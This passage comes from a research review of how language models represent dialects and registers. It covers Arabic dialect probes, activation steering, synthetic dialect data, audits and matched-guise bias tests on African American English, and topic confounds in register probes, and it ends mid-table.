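Arabic is a harder test, because its dialects have no sharp boundaries and share much of their vocabulary with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) used MADAR, a collection of the same travel phrases in the standard variety and the dialects of 25 cities. They ran 400 sentences per variety through two older multilingual models, BLOOM and mGPT, and recorded the hidden states of the words.

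First they clustered the hidden states and measured how well the clusters matched the varieties. Their measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the varieties and 1 when they match perfectly. Even two clusters that matched two equally common dialects for 80% of words would score only 0.28. The average score was about 0.2 in BLOOM and 0.1 in mGPT, well below the scores for separate languages. The clusters often mixed nearby cities, such as Rabat with Fes and Tunis with Sfax.

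The varieties blurred most in the middle layers. Separate languages also blur there in these two models, though over fewer layers, and Yang's English pairs were also most alike in the middle. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers mostly represent content, which parallel texts share, while the last layers determine the actual words. But languages can stay distinct. In a newer Llama model with 32 layers, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that probes identify separate languages with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

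Sallouh and colleagues then trained a linear probe to identify the variety from the hidden state of a single word. Depending on the layer, it was right 19% to 25% of the time in BLOOM and 14% to 21% in mGPT, compared with 3.8% for guessing. So the hidden states contain some information about dialect even where the clusters don't show it. The team reports no baseline that uses only the words themselves, and the probe's training and test sets consisted of individual words, so the same word could occur in both.

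Sallouh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models internally convert dialect into the standard variety. This might explain why chatbots often reply in Modern Standard Arabic to people who write in dialect. If models do this, the hidden states of dialect words should resemble the standard variety more than their own dialect. The researchers found no such shift towards the standard or any other variety. The test is rough, because it compares words at the same position in parallel sentences, and dialects can differ in word order and length. But the same method did detect a shift in the middle layers for separate languages, so it would probably have found a strong one between dialects.

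Only a few people wrote the sentences for each dialect, so the probe and the clusters may partly reflect the styles of individual writers. This would make the dialects look more distinct than they are.

### Why 99% and 25% do not conflict

The two probes had tasks of very different difficulty. Telling two equally common varieties apart takes 1 bit of information, and telling 26 apart takes 4.7 bits. A probe that is 99% accurate on two varieties supplies about 0.92 bits. One that is 25% accurate on 26 varieties supplies at least 0.41 bits, and more if it mostly mistakes cities for their neighbours. For example, a perfect reader who saw a word used only in Rabat and Fes could name the right city just half the time, but could always tell Rabat from Cairo.

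The probes also used different amounts of text. The English probe used a hidden state from after a whole problem, while the Arabic probe used a single word, which might be the same in a dozen dialects. Olsen, Touileb and Velldal (2023), in *Arabic dialect identification*, show how much a full sentence helps, even though MADAR's sentences average fewer than six words. They trained classifiers to choose among the same 26 varieties and scored them with F1, which combines the share of each variety's sentences that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are right. A classifier based on counts of word and letter sequences scored 67.3, and a version of BERT trained on Arabic and then on this task scored 63.4. Some test sentences are identical in several dialects, so no classifier could get them all right.

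If counts of letter sequences can identify a dialect better than a trained language model can, a probe's high score, including the English probe's, is weak evidence that a model represents more of a dialect than its surface features. To compare English with Arabic fairly, researchers would have to probe the same model for two varieties at a time, on texts of equal length, and report the score of a classifier that uses only surface features for each pair.

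### Neurons or directions?

In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states for each of ten Arab cities in three Arabic models and found the direction along which the averages differed most. Rabat and Tunis were far from Riyadh and Doha, with Beirut, Aleppo and Damascus in between, much as on a map. The cities can fall into a clear order even when the hidden states for their individual words overlap, because averaging cancels out chance differences between sentences and leaves small consistent ones.

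The team suggests that the models have learned a geography of Arabic. Shared vocabulary alone might produce the same pattern, since Olsen and colleagues found that dialects from the same region in MADAR tend to share the most words. Comparing the result with a map made only from word counts would show whether the hidden states capture anything beyond vocabulary.

Their steering experiments are more informative because they change what the models write. In two of the models, ALLaM and Fanar, the team selected neurons that were often active for some varieties and rarely for others. These made up less than 1% of all neurons and were mostly in the late layers. In Fanar, any two dialects shared about half of their selected neurons on average, but a dialect and the standard variety shared only 14%. In ALLaM, the figures were 40% and 9%. This fits with the standard variety not being a hub.

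The researchers then tried two ways of making the models write in a dialect. One multiplied the activity of that dialect's neurons by two or four. The other added a direction to the hidden states of one layer while the model wrote its first 30 tokens. This direction was the average difference between dialect sentences and their standard versions. An automatic classifier scored each reply by multiplying the probability that it was in dialect by the probability that it was in the right one. These are the scores for Egyptian Arabic:

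| Prompt and method | ALLaM | Fanar |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian prompt, no steering | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Egyptian prompt, neurons | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Egyptian prompt, direction | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Standard prompt, neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Standard prompt, direction | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Neurons could strengthen a dialect already in the prompt but could not introduce one, while the direction could do both, at least for Egyptian. Elozeiri and colleagues explain the difference by showing that each dialect's neurons could reproduce only 5% to 21% of its direction. Some of that overlap is due to chance. In ALLaM, the neurons for Rabat covered 19.3% of the direction, but random neurons covered 18.9%. For Cairo the figures were 20.6% and 11.5%, so the Cairo neurons do seem to be specifically related to the dialect.

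Steering with directions from standard prompts succeeds for only some dialects, and mainly in ALLaM, although the paper reports success more generally. A language model rated the authenticity of the replies from 1 to 5. ALLaM's Egyptian replies averaged 4.1, but Fanar's Saudi replies averaged 1.1. For Moroccan prompts, human raters found Fanar's steered replies more authentic but less fluent and coherent than its ordinary ones.

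Successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to determine which variety it writes in. Both models also had extra training to follow instructions in Arabic, so finding out whether next-word prediction alone produces such directions would require repeating the test on base models.

### Who wrote the dialect?

Few texts exist in two dialects, so experimenters have to make at least one version, and their method affects what a probe can find. Many use Multi-VALUE, a program that applies rules to rewrite Standard American English into other dialects. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that the program's rules come from a database in which 84 linguists recorded how common 235 features are in 51 dialects of English. Speakers of several of these dialects checked whether the program's sentences were grammatical.

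Rules let the experimenter change known features and leave the rest of the text alone. But they apply each feature with a fixed probability, while a speaker may use more dialect features with friends than in a job application. In an experiment for *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers compared conversations from an earlier automatic system with ones from a new system that linguists had helped to design. They preferred the new ones about 99% of the time, and often described the earlier system's grammar as awkward or wrong. This shows that the new system is better, but not that its text could pass for a native speaker's.

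Results can depend on whether the dialect text is natural or made by rules. Yang used a separate model to rate how similar texts are in meaning. Rule-made versions in five dialects all scored above 0.98 against the standard originals, higher than any text with typing noise. Tweets by writers of African American English scored 0.92 against standard versions written by people, lower than tweets with 5% of their characters replaced (0.956). Dialect therefore seems to change meaning less than noise does in rule-made text, but not always in natural text. The rules may change too little, or the people who rewrote the tweets may have changed more than the dialect, for instance by tidying up slang and spelling. If they did, a probe trained on the tweets would partly learn to tell formal from informal English.

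Researchers often label naturally written text that has no parallel version by where the writer lives. *Arabic Dialect Identification in the Wild* (2020) reports that a classifier classified 71% of a set of tweets labelled by country as Modern Standard Arabic. A probe trained on such labels would learn little about dialect and perhaps a good deal about local topics.

Some studies use dialect text written by a language model. For *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o translated standard text into five dialects after seeing three examples of each. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) combines natural tweets in African American English with model-written versions in two Nigerian varieties, which two native speakers checked. The paper acknowledges that the Nigerian features reflect what a model has learned about these varieties. Using such text to test whether models represent a dialect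 is partly circular, because a model would easily recognise a similar model's stereotype of the dialect.

An experiment on Korean measured how misleading artificial dialect can be. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained copies of one model on real dialect sentences and on sentences made by inserting regional words and endings into standard Korean. Han then calculated how much of the improvement from real data the artificial data could match:

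recovery = (score with artificial data − untrained score) / (score with real data − untrained score)

Before this extra training, the model scored 24.7% at naming a sentence's region. It scored 79.4% after training on real data and 74.6% after training on the largest artificial set, so the artificial data produced 91% of the gain that real data did. It produced only 64% of the gain at putting dialect sentences into standard Korean. The artificial sentences taught the model to recognise a dialect much better than to interpret one, so naming dialects, which is all that most dialect probes measure, may require only a small part of what a speaker knows.

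Han also scored the models' own dialect writing by counting regional words and endings from a list. The rules that generated the training sentences could produce every item on that list. When Han withheld a fifth of the items from the rules and counted only those, recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. Measures that didn't use the list hardly changed. The model had learned individual items rather than a dialect from which it could infer the missing ones. Researchers could test probes in the same way, by training them on texts with some of a dialect's features and testing them on texts with only the others.

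## Do models follow a dialect's own grammar, and what do they infer about its speakers?

A model can recognise a dialect and still treat its grammar as mistakes. Most grammar tests would not reveal this, because their answer keys also mark it as wrong. For example, "I don't have any problems" is grammatical in Standard American English and "I don't have no problems" is not, so a test based on that variety counts a preference for the second sentence as an error. But the second sentence is grammatical in African American English, where speakers can mark a single negation in several places, as in "Ain't nobody said nothing". Linguists call this pattern negative concord. Many languages require it, and *BLiMPPI* lists Polish, Turkish and Spanish among them. The Spanish "No vi nada" ("I saw nothing") is word for word "I didn't see nothing".

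If a model infers from earlier text that the writer uses African American English, it should assign "no problems" a higher probability. A test based on the standard variety can't distinguish this sensible prediction from ignorance of grammar.

### Testing a dialect by its own rules

Testing whether a model knows a dialect's grammar requires pairs of sentences that both use the dialect's forms, but only one of which follows its rules. In African American English, "be" describes a habitual action, so "He be walking to school every day" is grammatical and "He be walking to school right now" is not. A test based on Standard English would count both as wrong, while a model that had learned "be" only as a marker of the dialect would accept both. Because "every day" and "right now" differ in frequency, a fair test would also measure how probable each is after "He walks to school" and "He is walking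 to school".

Someone also has to decide which sentences the dialect allows. The questionnaire that *DialectGen* (2025) uses to match speakers to dialects does this well. It shows people an excerpt beside a standard version and asks them to accept the excerpt only if it follows the rules of their own variety and can mean the same thing as the standard version.

Minimal pairs for a regional variety can test its standard form rather than everyday speech. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) takes 1,761 pairs from a public language guide published by Quebec's French-language office. The pairs cover 20 areas of grammar and usage, and twelve native speakers chose the better sentence in each. For negation, the guide accepts "je ne pouvais pas" ("I couldn't") and rejects "je pouvais pas", although French speakers often drop "ne" in conversation. The twelve speakers chose the sentence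 the guide accepts in 93% of the negation pairs, and most of the larger models did so in about 95%. These scores show that models know the norm taught in Quebec schools, but not whether they know when people in Quebec leave out "ne".

The 77 models that Beauchemin and colleagues tested did worst on prepositions without an object, as in "la poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre" ("the beam that Michel hit his head on"). The best of the main models scored 60%, while the speakers' majority choice matched the answer key 84% of the time. In the paper's example, this sentence is correct and the version with "contre elle" ("on it") is wrong, but the paper's description of the rule suggests the opposite. If the example is right, the models may be rejecting a construction that Quebec speakers accept.

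### The African American English audit

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) is a large test of whether models prefer African American English or Standard American English. It uses tweets that earlier researchers had linked to African American writers through location data and social networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English, which gave 17,479 matched sets. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of them.

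The team cut each tweet and its translation at matching points. "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, can continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room". The score for a model is

log P(dialect continuation | dialect context) − log P(standard continuation | dialect context)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to continuing in the dialect than to switching to the standard form. To use invented numbers, if the dialect continuation has a probability of 2 in a billion and the standard one 8 in a billion, the score is log₂(2/8), or −2 bits.

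To interpret this, we also need the model's probabilities after the standard context, "But I'm not doing any dishes". Suppose the standard continuation is 32 times as probable as the dialect one there, a lead of 5 bits. The dialect context then reduces that lead to 2 bits, so the model responds to the dialect, but not enough to make the dialect continuation more probable.

The team tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Even after a dialect context, the standard continuation was easier to predict for all six, as measured by average surprisal per token. The researchers also showed the models both continuations and asked which was better. The table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the standard one.

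| Model | After a standard context | After a dialect context |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Five of the six models chose the standard less often after a dialect context, so they take the variety into account, but only Gemma usually switched to the dialect. These percentages depend on where the sentences are cut. When the team cut them at their midpoint instead, Phi-4 chose the dialect continuation 60% of the time rather than 40%. The team attributes this to badly matched cuts, which leave missing or repeated words where the context meets a continuation from the other version. That makes the continuation look wrong for reasons unrelated to dialect.

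The paper relies more on the sum of the standard's leads in the two contexts, which would be 5 + 2 = 7 bits in the invented example. This sum was positive in every model, no matter where the team cut the sentences. But a model that switched correctly, favouring the standard by 8 bits after a standard context and the dialect by 1 bit after a dialect context, would also score 8 − 1 = 7 bits. A positive sum shows that a model leans towards the standard overall, but only the score for dialect contexts can show whether it "corrects" the dialect.

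The source of the texts also favours the standard, because the dialect continuations are people's tweets, while a language model, Gemini, wrote the standard ones. One tweet ends "less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", which Gemini turned into "less than one minute, it will hang up". A model that prefers the translation may just prefer ordinary spelling and capitals. Using Gemini's back-translations as the dialect continuations would remove much of this difference, but the team used them only in a separate test of how models label a tweet's sentiment.

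To see which features push models most towards the standard, the team sorted the tweets into four groups:

- auxiliary verbs, as in "we was" or "finna" (about to)
- markers of habit or completion, as in "he be working"
- words before the verb, as in "she done finished"
- constructions that involve the whole clause, mainly negative concord

The overall lean towards the standard was largest for the clause-level group in all six models. Negative concord is therefore the most likely cause, but the total also grows with the length of a continuation and with every other unusual word in it. Pairs that differ only in "no" and "any" would show how much the negation itself contributes.

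### Steering towards the dialect

The researchers then tried to change the preference without retraining the models. For each model, they calculated a direction from the standard to the dialect, using the average difference between hidden states over 7,000 pairs of contexts.

To decide where to add the direction, they added random noise to the model's input at dialect words, then restored the original hidden state one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this best recovered the preference for the dialect and added the direction there while the model ran, with more weight on the layers that had the largest effect.

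After dialect contexts, steering raised the share of dialect choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, for example from 39% to 58% in Phi-4. After standard contexts, the share of standard choices changed by less than three points. Steering therefore mostly strengthened the models' response to dialect contexts, rather than making dialect words more likely in every context.

Three native speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 10%. They also found the dialect exaggerated or forced in 35% of the unsteered continuations and 5% of the steered ones. So the unsteered models often wrote dialect badly, which counting dialect features would not reveal.

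Two details weaken the case that the team found the specific place where models choose a variety. Adding the same direction to four random layers reduced the overall lean roughly 30% to 70% as much as adding it to the chosen layers. The team also didn't compare different directions, so it is unclear how much a random one would have reduced the lean. Separately, Gemma without steering chose the dialect after a dialect context 63% of the time in the main audit but only 43% of the time in the steering experiment. The steering test used 2,000 pairs, too many for chance to explain a 20-point gap, so something else about the two experiments must have differed.

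Still, steering shows that the models can write more convincing dialect than they normally do.

### What models infer about the writer

The variety a tweet is written in can also change how a model classifies its sentiment. In the audit, each model labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and 15% to 53% of tweets received different labels in the dialect and standard versions. Part of this is inconsistency, since Llama and DeepSeek often labelled two dialect versions of the same tweet differently. But among tweets whose two dialect versions received the same label, 13% to 48% still received a different label in the standard version.

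Matched guise probing tests what a model infers about the person. Sociolinguists developed the original method for human listeners, who rate the speakers in recordings that differ in dialect or language. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted it for language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They gave a model the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, in a frame such as "A person who says … is", and compared the probabilities of words for character traits. For one pair of texts and one trait, the score is

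log [ P(trait | dialect text) / P(trait | standard text) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after the dialect text and 0.002 after the standard text, the score is log₂(0.004/0.002), or 1 bit. Averaging the scores over many pairs of texts shows which traits the model associates with the dialect. The prompt never mentions race or names the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues found that models linked African American English to more negative traits, including "lazy" and "dirty". The dialect also affected the models' predictions about people's jobs and criminal guilt. Larger models and models trained on human feedback were no better.

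*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the test with a Llama model, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. It used 2,019 tweets that Hofmann's team had also used, along with standard versions written by crowd workers. The models rated each text from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. The dialect versions generally scored lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones.

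The gap widened when the models rated both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants, although tests on other Llama models did not consistently show this increase when the dialects were unnamed. The gap widened further when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann's team had found less prejudice when a group was named, so the newer result suggests that safety training does not reliably suppress bias even in that case.

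Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it rated them side by side. The training apparently improved the model's answers to one kind of question without removing the underlying association between dialect and traits.

The models may also be reacting to spelling and formality, which crowd workers can change along with the dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) controls its pairs more tightly by applying nine known dialect features, such as negative concord and habitual "be", to 35 short standard texts. Informal standard English with the same number of misspellings would be another useful comparison. The pattern also appears outside African American English. Kondapally and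 colleagues report that Bui and colleagues found models attach more negative traits to writers of some German dialects than to writers of Standard German.

The models Hofmann tested included GPT-2, which had only learned to predict the next word, so a model can learn to link negative concord with laziness from text alone, without anyone labelling it that way. If novels, news reports and jokes often place a dialect beside unflattering descriptions of its speakers, a model that links the two will predict those texts better. The link reflects how people write about the speakers, even though it is false about the speakers themselves. It can still harm applicants if an employer uses the model to rank them, whether or not the model holds any opinion.

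### Recognising a dialect and writing it

A model only has to recognise a dialect to link it to its speakers. Writing the dialect is harder, and models that are good at one can be poor at the other. In November 2026, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, tested both abilities on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. The interviewers were African Americans whom the speakers knew well, which makes people less likely to shift towards standard English.

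In the recognition test, a model read five turns of conversation and decided which of five grammatical features occurred in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.69 without it. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65. The lower scores came mainly from reporting features that were not there.

In the production test, the models wrote the next turn, and a separate classifier looked for the same features. It found at least one in 14% of the speakers' real turns, compared with 7.5% of turns by GPT-4.1 mini and 7.1% by Gemini without reasoning. Gemini with reasoning, the best model at detecting the features, had the lowest rate, at 5.0%.

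The comparison with people is rough, because the 14% figure comes from only 100 turns. The prompt may also have made the models' language more standard, because it included a one-line summary in standard English of what the speaker was about to say, and a model could partly copy its wording. The difference between Gemini's two settings is more reliable, because both used the same prompts and produced 5,000 turns. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning, which relies on mathematics and code, favours standard language.

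Asking models for the dialect directly does not solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three chat models play an African American interviewee, then counted dialect features per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Real interviews | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
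| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |

The models used dialect features in the wrong proportions as well as the wrong amounts. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers did, and negative concord about a third as often. When asked for tweets instead, GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as real Twitter users. The models also tended to use these features with different subjects than people do, so they had not learned where speakers use them.

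The human counts are imprecise. Negative concord is six times as common as "ain't" in the table, but the two were almost equally common in samples that Dunlap and McCoy drew from the same interviews to check their method. Even so, no plausible correction would bring GPT-4o mini's rate of negative concord close to the speakers' rate.

The invented interviews often included absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. These stories are weaker evidence about dialect than the matched guise results, because the prompt included an instruction to be African American, which could have produced the stereotype on its own.

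Other dialects of English show a similar gap. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models further on about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English. It then fine-tuned versions of the models to answer in Australian, Indian or Northern British English, using answers that a rule-based program had converted into each dialect. Before this fine-tuning, the models' answers contained almost no dialect features, even after the extra 20 million tokens.

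Two people familiar with each variety compared the dialect-tuned version of Llama with the ordinary chat version. Leaving out ties, they judged the tuned version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, no better than chance.

Painter and colleagues also rewarded models for each dialect feature that a classifier detected. The method that raised this count most was not the judges' first choice for any of the three varieties. One of its answers, meant to be Northern British, included the phrase "align with me core values" in a sentence about decisions. Using "me" for "my" is a real feature of the dialect, but its speakers are unlikely to use it in that sentence. Knowing a dialect includes knowing which forms suit which topics and situations, and counting features doesn't measure this.

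### Training text or instruction tuning?

Nearly all of these results come from instruction-tuned models, so the preference for the standard could come from the training text, the tuning or both. The training text must be part of the explanation, because so little of it is in African American English. De Timmerman and colleagues, citing Deas and colleagues, add that much of what there is comes from performance, such as song lyrics, rather than ordinary talk. A model trained on such text could learn an exaggerated version of the dialect even before tuning.

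Instruction tuning could then make a model less likely to use the dialect. People who rate a chatbot's answers may mark dialect down as incorrect, and reward models trained on those ratings would pass the penalty on to the chatbot. A 2025 study by Joel Mire and colleagues found that reward models prefer answers in standard English even when the user writes in African American English. Yang's tests, which varied the dialect of the question, found no consistent preference, so the effect may depend on whether the dialect is in the question or the answer.

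ChatGPT's output is consistent with a pressure towards correct grammar. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, had it write interviews and measured how often it switched between two ways of saying the same thing. It left out "that" in sentences like "I think (that) he left" about as often as people do, but it hardly varied when one form counts as bad grammar. Duncan attributes this to both the training text and the human feedback, though testing a finished chatbot cannot show how much each contributes.

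Tuning doesn't always make a model favour the standard. In the Quebec test, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B preferred the formal "ne … pas" less often than the base version did. The paper gives the drop as 96% to 85% in one place and 95% to 89% in another. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that tuning damaged the model's knowledge of formal grammar. But people say "je pouvais pas" in conversation, and a model trained for conversation might come to expect it.

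Even the base models in *DiaLLM* showed almost no dialect, but this is weak evidence that the training text is responsible. The test questions were short and mostly in standard English, so nothing in them would lead a base model to continue in Indian English. A fair test would start from a passage in the dialect.

The most direct experiment would compute the audit's score for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, using the same tweets. If the tuned model scored −2.5 bits and the base model −2, most of the preference for the standard would come from the training text. If the base model instead scored +1, tuning would have reversed the preference learned from that text. Researchers would also need to test both versions on ordinary minimal pairs. Instruction tuning can distort sentence probabilities in general, as White and Arase found with Gemma, and a lower dialect score might just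 reflect that distortion.

The same comparison would work for writing. A base model can continue an interview transcript without instructions or a summary, so researchers could compare how often the base model and its chat version use the dialect's features. Native speakers would also need to judge the results, because a base model could match people's 14% rate while using the right forms in the wrong places.

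## Do models distinguish registers and writing styles from topics?

A dialect researcher can write the same content in two varieties, as with "He be driving" and "He usually drives". Register is harder to separate from content because a situation affects both what people talk about and how they say it. Leases cover rent and repairs, for example, and indemnity clauses rarely come up in chats. If a model's hidden states differ between leases and chats, the difference may reflect the subject, the wording or both. To study register by itself, researchers need to describe it without referring to the subject.

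### Counting features

The linguist Douglas Biber published a widely used description of registers in 1988. It uses 67 features of vocabulary and grammar that a program can count (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026, *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*). These include contractions ("can't"), first-person pronouns, nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") and passives that don't mention who acted ("the deposit was returned").

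Biber counted linguistic features in texts from 23 registers and looked for features that vary together. For example, texts with many contractions usually have many pronouns and few nominalisations. He found six such patterns, which linguists call dimensions. One runs from involved language, such as talk between friends, to informational language, such as a research article. Another separates storytelling from other kinds of text.

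A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum over the features:

dimension score = Σ weight × (rate in this text − average rate) / standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat has 30 contractions per 1,000 words. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 10, the chat scores 2 on contractions. If it also has 5 nominalisations per 1,000 words, where the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, it scores −1.5 on nominalisations. With a weight of 1 for contractions and −1 for nominalisations, the total is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, well towards the involved end.

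Such features can separate groups of writers within one school subject. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) found that students' statistics reports from before language models became common had more first-person pronouns, contractions and words like "well" and "anyway" than writing by experts or language models.

### How a formality probe can turn out to detect topic

Most probes learn from hidden states rather than from a list of features, so nothing stops them from using the subject. Imagine a researcher who wants a probe for formality and collects 1,000 texts:

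| | About renting | About football |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 450 | 50 |
| Informal | 50 | 450 |

Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers. The first is 1 for texts about renting and −1 for texts about football, and the second is 0.3 for formal texts and −0.3 for informal ones. The model then represents formality perfectly, but formality changes the hidden state less than topic does.

The researcher builds a probe by subtracting the average informal text from the average formal one. The averages are (0.8, 0.3) for formal and (−0.8, −0.3) for informal, so the probe's direction is (1.6, 0.6). A formal match report at (−1, 0.3) scores −1.6 + 0.18 = −1.42, and the probe labels it informal. A casual message about the rent scores 1.42, and the probe labels it formal. The probe mislabels every formal football text and every informal renting text, but its accuracy is still 90% because those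 texts make up only 100 of the 1,000.

With 250 texts in each cell, the formal and informal texts would have the same average topic. The direction would become (0, 0.6), and the probe would classify every text correctly. The hidden states are the same in both cases, so the choice of examples causes the errors.

Researchers can separate register from topic in several ways. They can have someone rewrite the same content in another register, though the rewriter may change more than the register. They can balance the topics so that each register covers them equally. Or they can test a probe on topics absent from its training data, for instance by training it on texts about renting and testing it on texts about illness.

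Studies of individual authors face the same problem, since people return to their favourite subjects. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) notes that topic helps to identify the author in some datasets, and calls the separation of style from content an open question. Yang and Carpuat controlled for topic in their test sets of Reddit authors. One set contains only authors who post in the same forum, so the subject says little about who wrote a post. Another contains authors whose 16 posts come from at least 13 forums, so no author has a single subject. The task was to rewrite a text in another author's style, given an example of that author's writing. The researchers also measured how many words the result shared with the example, because a model could score well on an automatic measure of style by copying the example's content.

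Without such controls, a high score is hard to interpret. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), probes on Mistral-7B did better at identifying a text's genre than at learning a control task. According to the paper, scores should rise as the genres differ more from each other. But genres that differ more in wording usually also differ more in subject, so the genres that are easiest to separate are the least informative about register.

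### Text types that cluster without labels

Clustering avoids training a probe on labels, but the clusters can still mainly reflect topic. In the best-known example, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union laws, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and messages. They averaged each model's last-layer hidden states over each sentence, reduced the averages to their main directions of variation, and clustered the sentences automatically.

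To score the result, they labelled each cluster with its most common source and calculated the share of sentences whose source matched the label. For comparison, they also clustered the sentences with word2vec, an older method that represents each word with the same list of numbers in every context.

| | 5 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base version) | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-2 | 70.3% | 82.6% |
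| word2vec | 53.7% | 73.4% |

The models received no information about which sources existed, so the differences between these text types must be prominent in the hidden states. GPT-2 is the closest of the three to current language models because it also learned by predicting the next word. But its result depends on the method. When the researchers skipped the step that keeps only the main directions of variation, GPT-2's score with five clusters fell to 38%, below word2vec's 46%.

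Word2vec's scores also suggest that much of the clustering comes from vocabulary. An average of fixed word vectors ignores word order, yet with 15 clusters it scores within about nine points of GPT-2. Words like "dose" and "Regulation" make it much easier to separate medical text from legal text.

The misplaced sentences in the BERT clusters are more revealing than the scores. Three of them were grouped by subject rather than by kind of text. A subtitle in which a character introduces himself as "high priest of the boars" was placed with the Koran, and one about the International Criminal Court was placed with the laws. The phrase "Viruses and virus-like organisms", from a law, was placed with the medical texts.

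Other mistakes suggest that register also affects the clusters. "What is Avonex?" comes from a medical document about a drug, but BERT's clusters placed it with the subtitles. Of the 372 sentences wrongly placed there, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all the sentences. Subtitles cover many subjects, so they may cluster together because of their conversational wording. The clusters therefore reflect both topic and register, but the experiment cannot measure how much each contributes.

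Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, reduced the influence of topic by having models answer a single prompt many times, with more randomness than usual. They then found the main directions along which the hidden states varied. A program labelled each direction from the texts at its two ends, and the researchers compared the labels with 245 descriptions of style from people. In two Qwen models and a small Llama model, the method found differences that people also noticed. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, its precision was only 35.3%, because the largest differences concerned the structure of the answers. Style can therefore be among the most prominent differences when the task is fixed, but not in every model.

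### Informal language in English, Hebrew and Russian

The most detailed study of register inside a model concerns slang. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) examined whether the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-IT has one representation of informal language or a separate one for each language.

The team chose words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire", so that a probe for slang could not succeed just by recognising slang words. They collected 2,835 uses in English, 4,527 in Hebrew and 1,259 in Russian. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the unlabelled uses.

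A sparse autoencoder turned the hidden state at each of these words into 131,072 possible features, few of them active at once. For every feature i, the researchers calculated

Δᵢ = P(feature active | slang sense) − P(feature active | literal sense)

In layer 20, for example, one feature was active on 59.9% of English slang uses and 7.8% of literal ones, a difference (Δ) of about 0.52. The same feature was active on 24.0% of slang uses and 2.8% of literal ones in Hebrew, and on 28.8% and 1.3% in Russian.

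The team took the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Ten features in layer 20 and nine in layer 9 were on all three lists. When the team shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would explain, but small. Another 210 features in layer 20 were on only one language's list, so most of what distinguishes slang in this model is language-specific.

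About half of the shared features make recognisably informal English words more likely, such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". The rest have no obvious theme. No feature works as a general slang detector. One of the best is right 97% of the time when it is active, but it misses three quarters of the slang.

### Steering formality in nine languages

To test whether the shared features affect what the model writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten features in layer 20. They added this average to the hidden states while the model completed 20 openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". They used six strengths, from −150 (towards formal) to 100 (towards informal), and tested six languages besides the three the features came from. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1.

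The table gives the correlation between steering strength and formality rating over 120 completions per language. A negative value means informal steering lowered the rating.

| Language | Correlation | Used to find the features |
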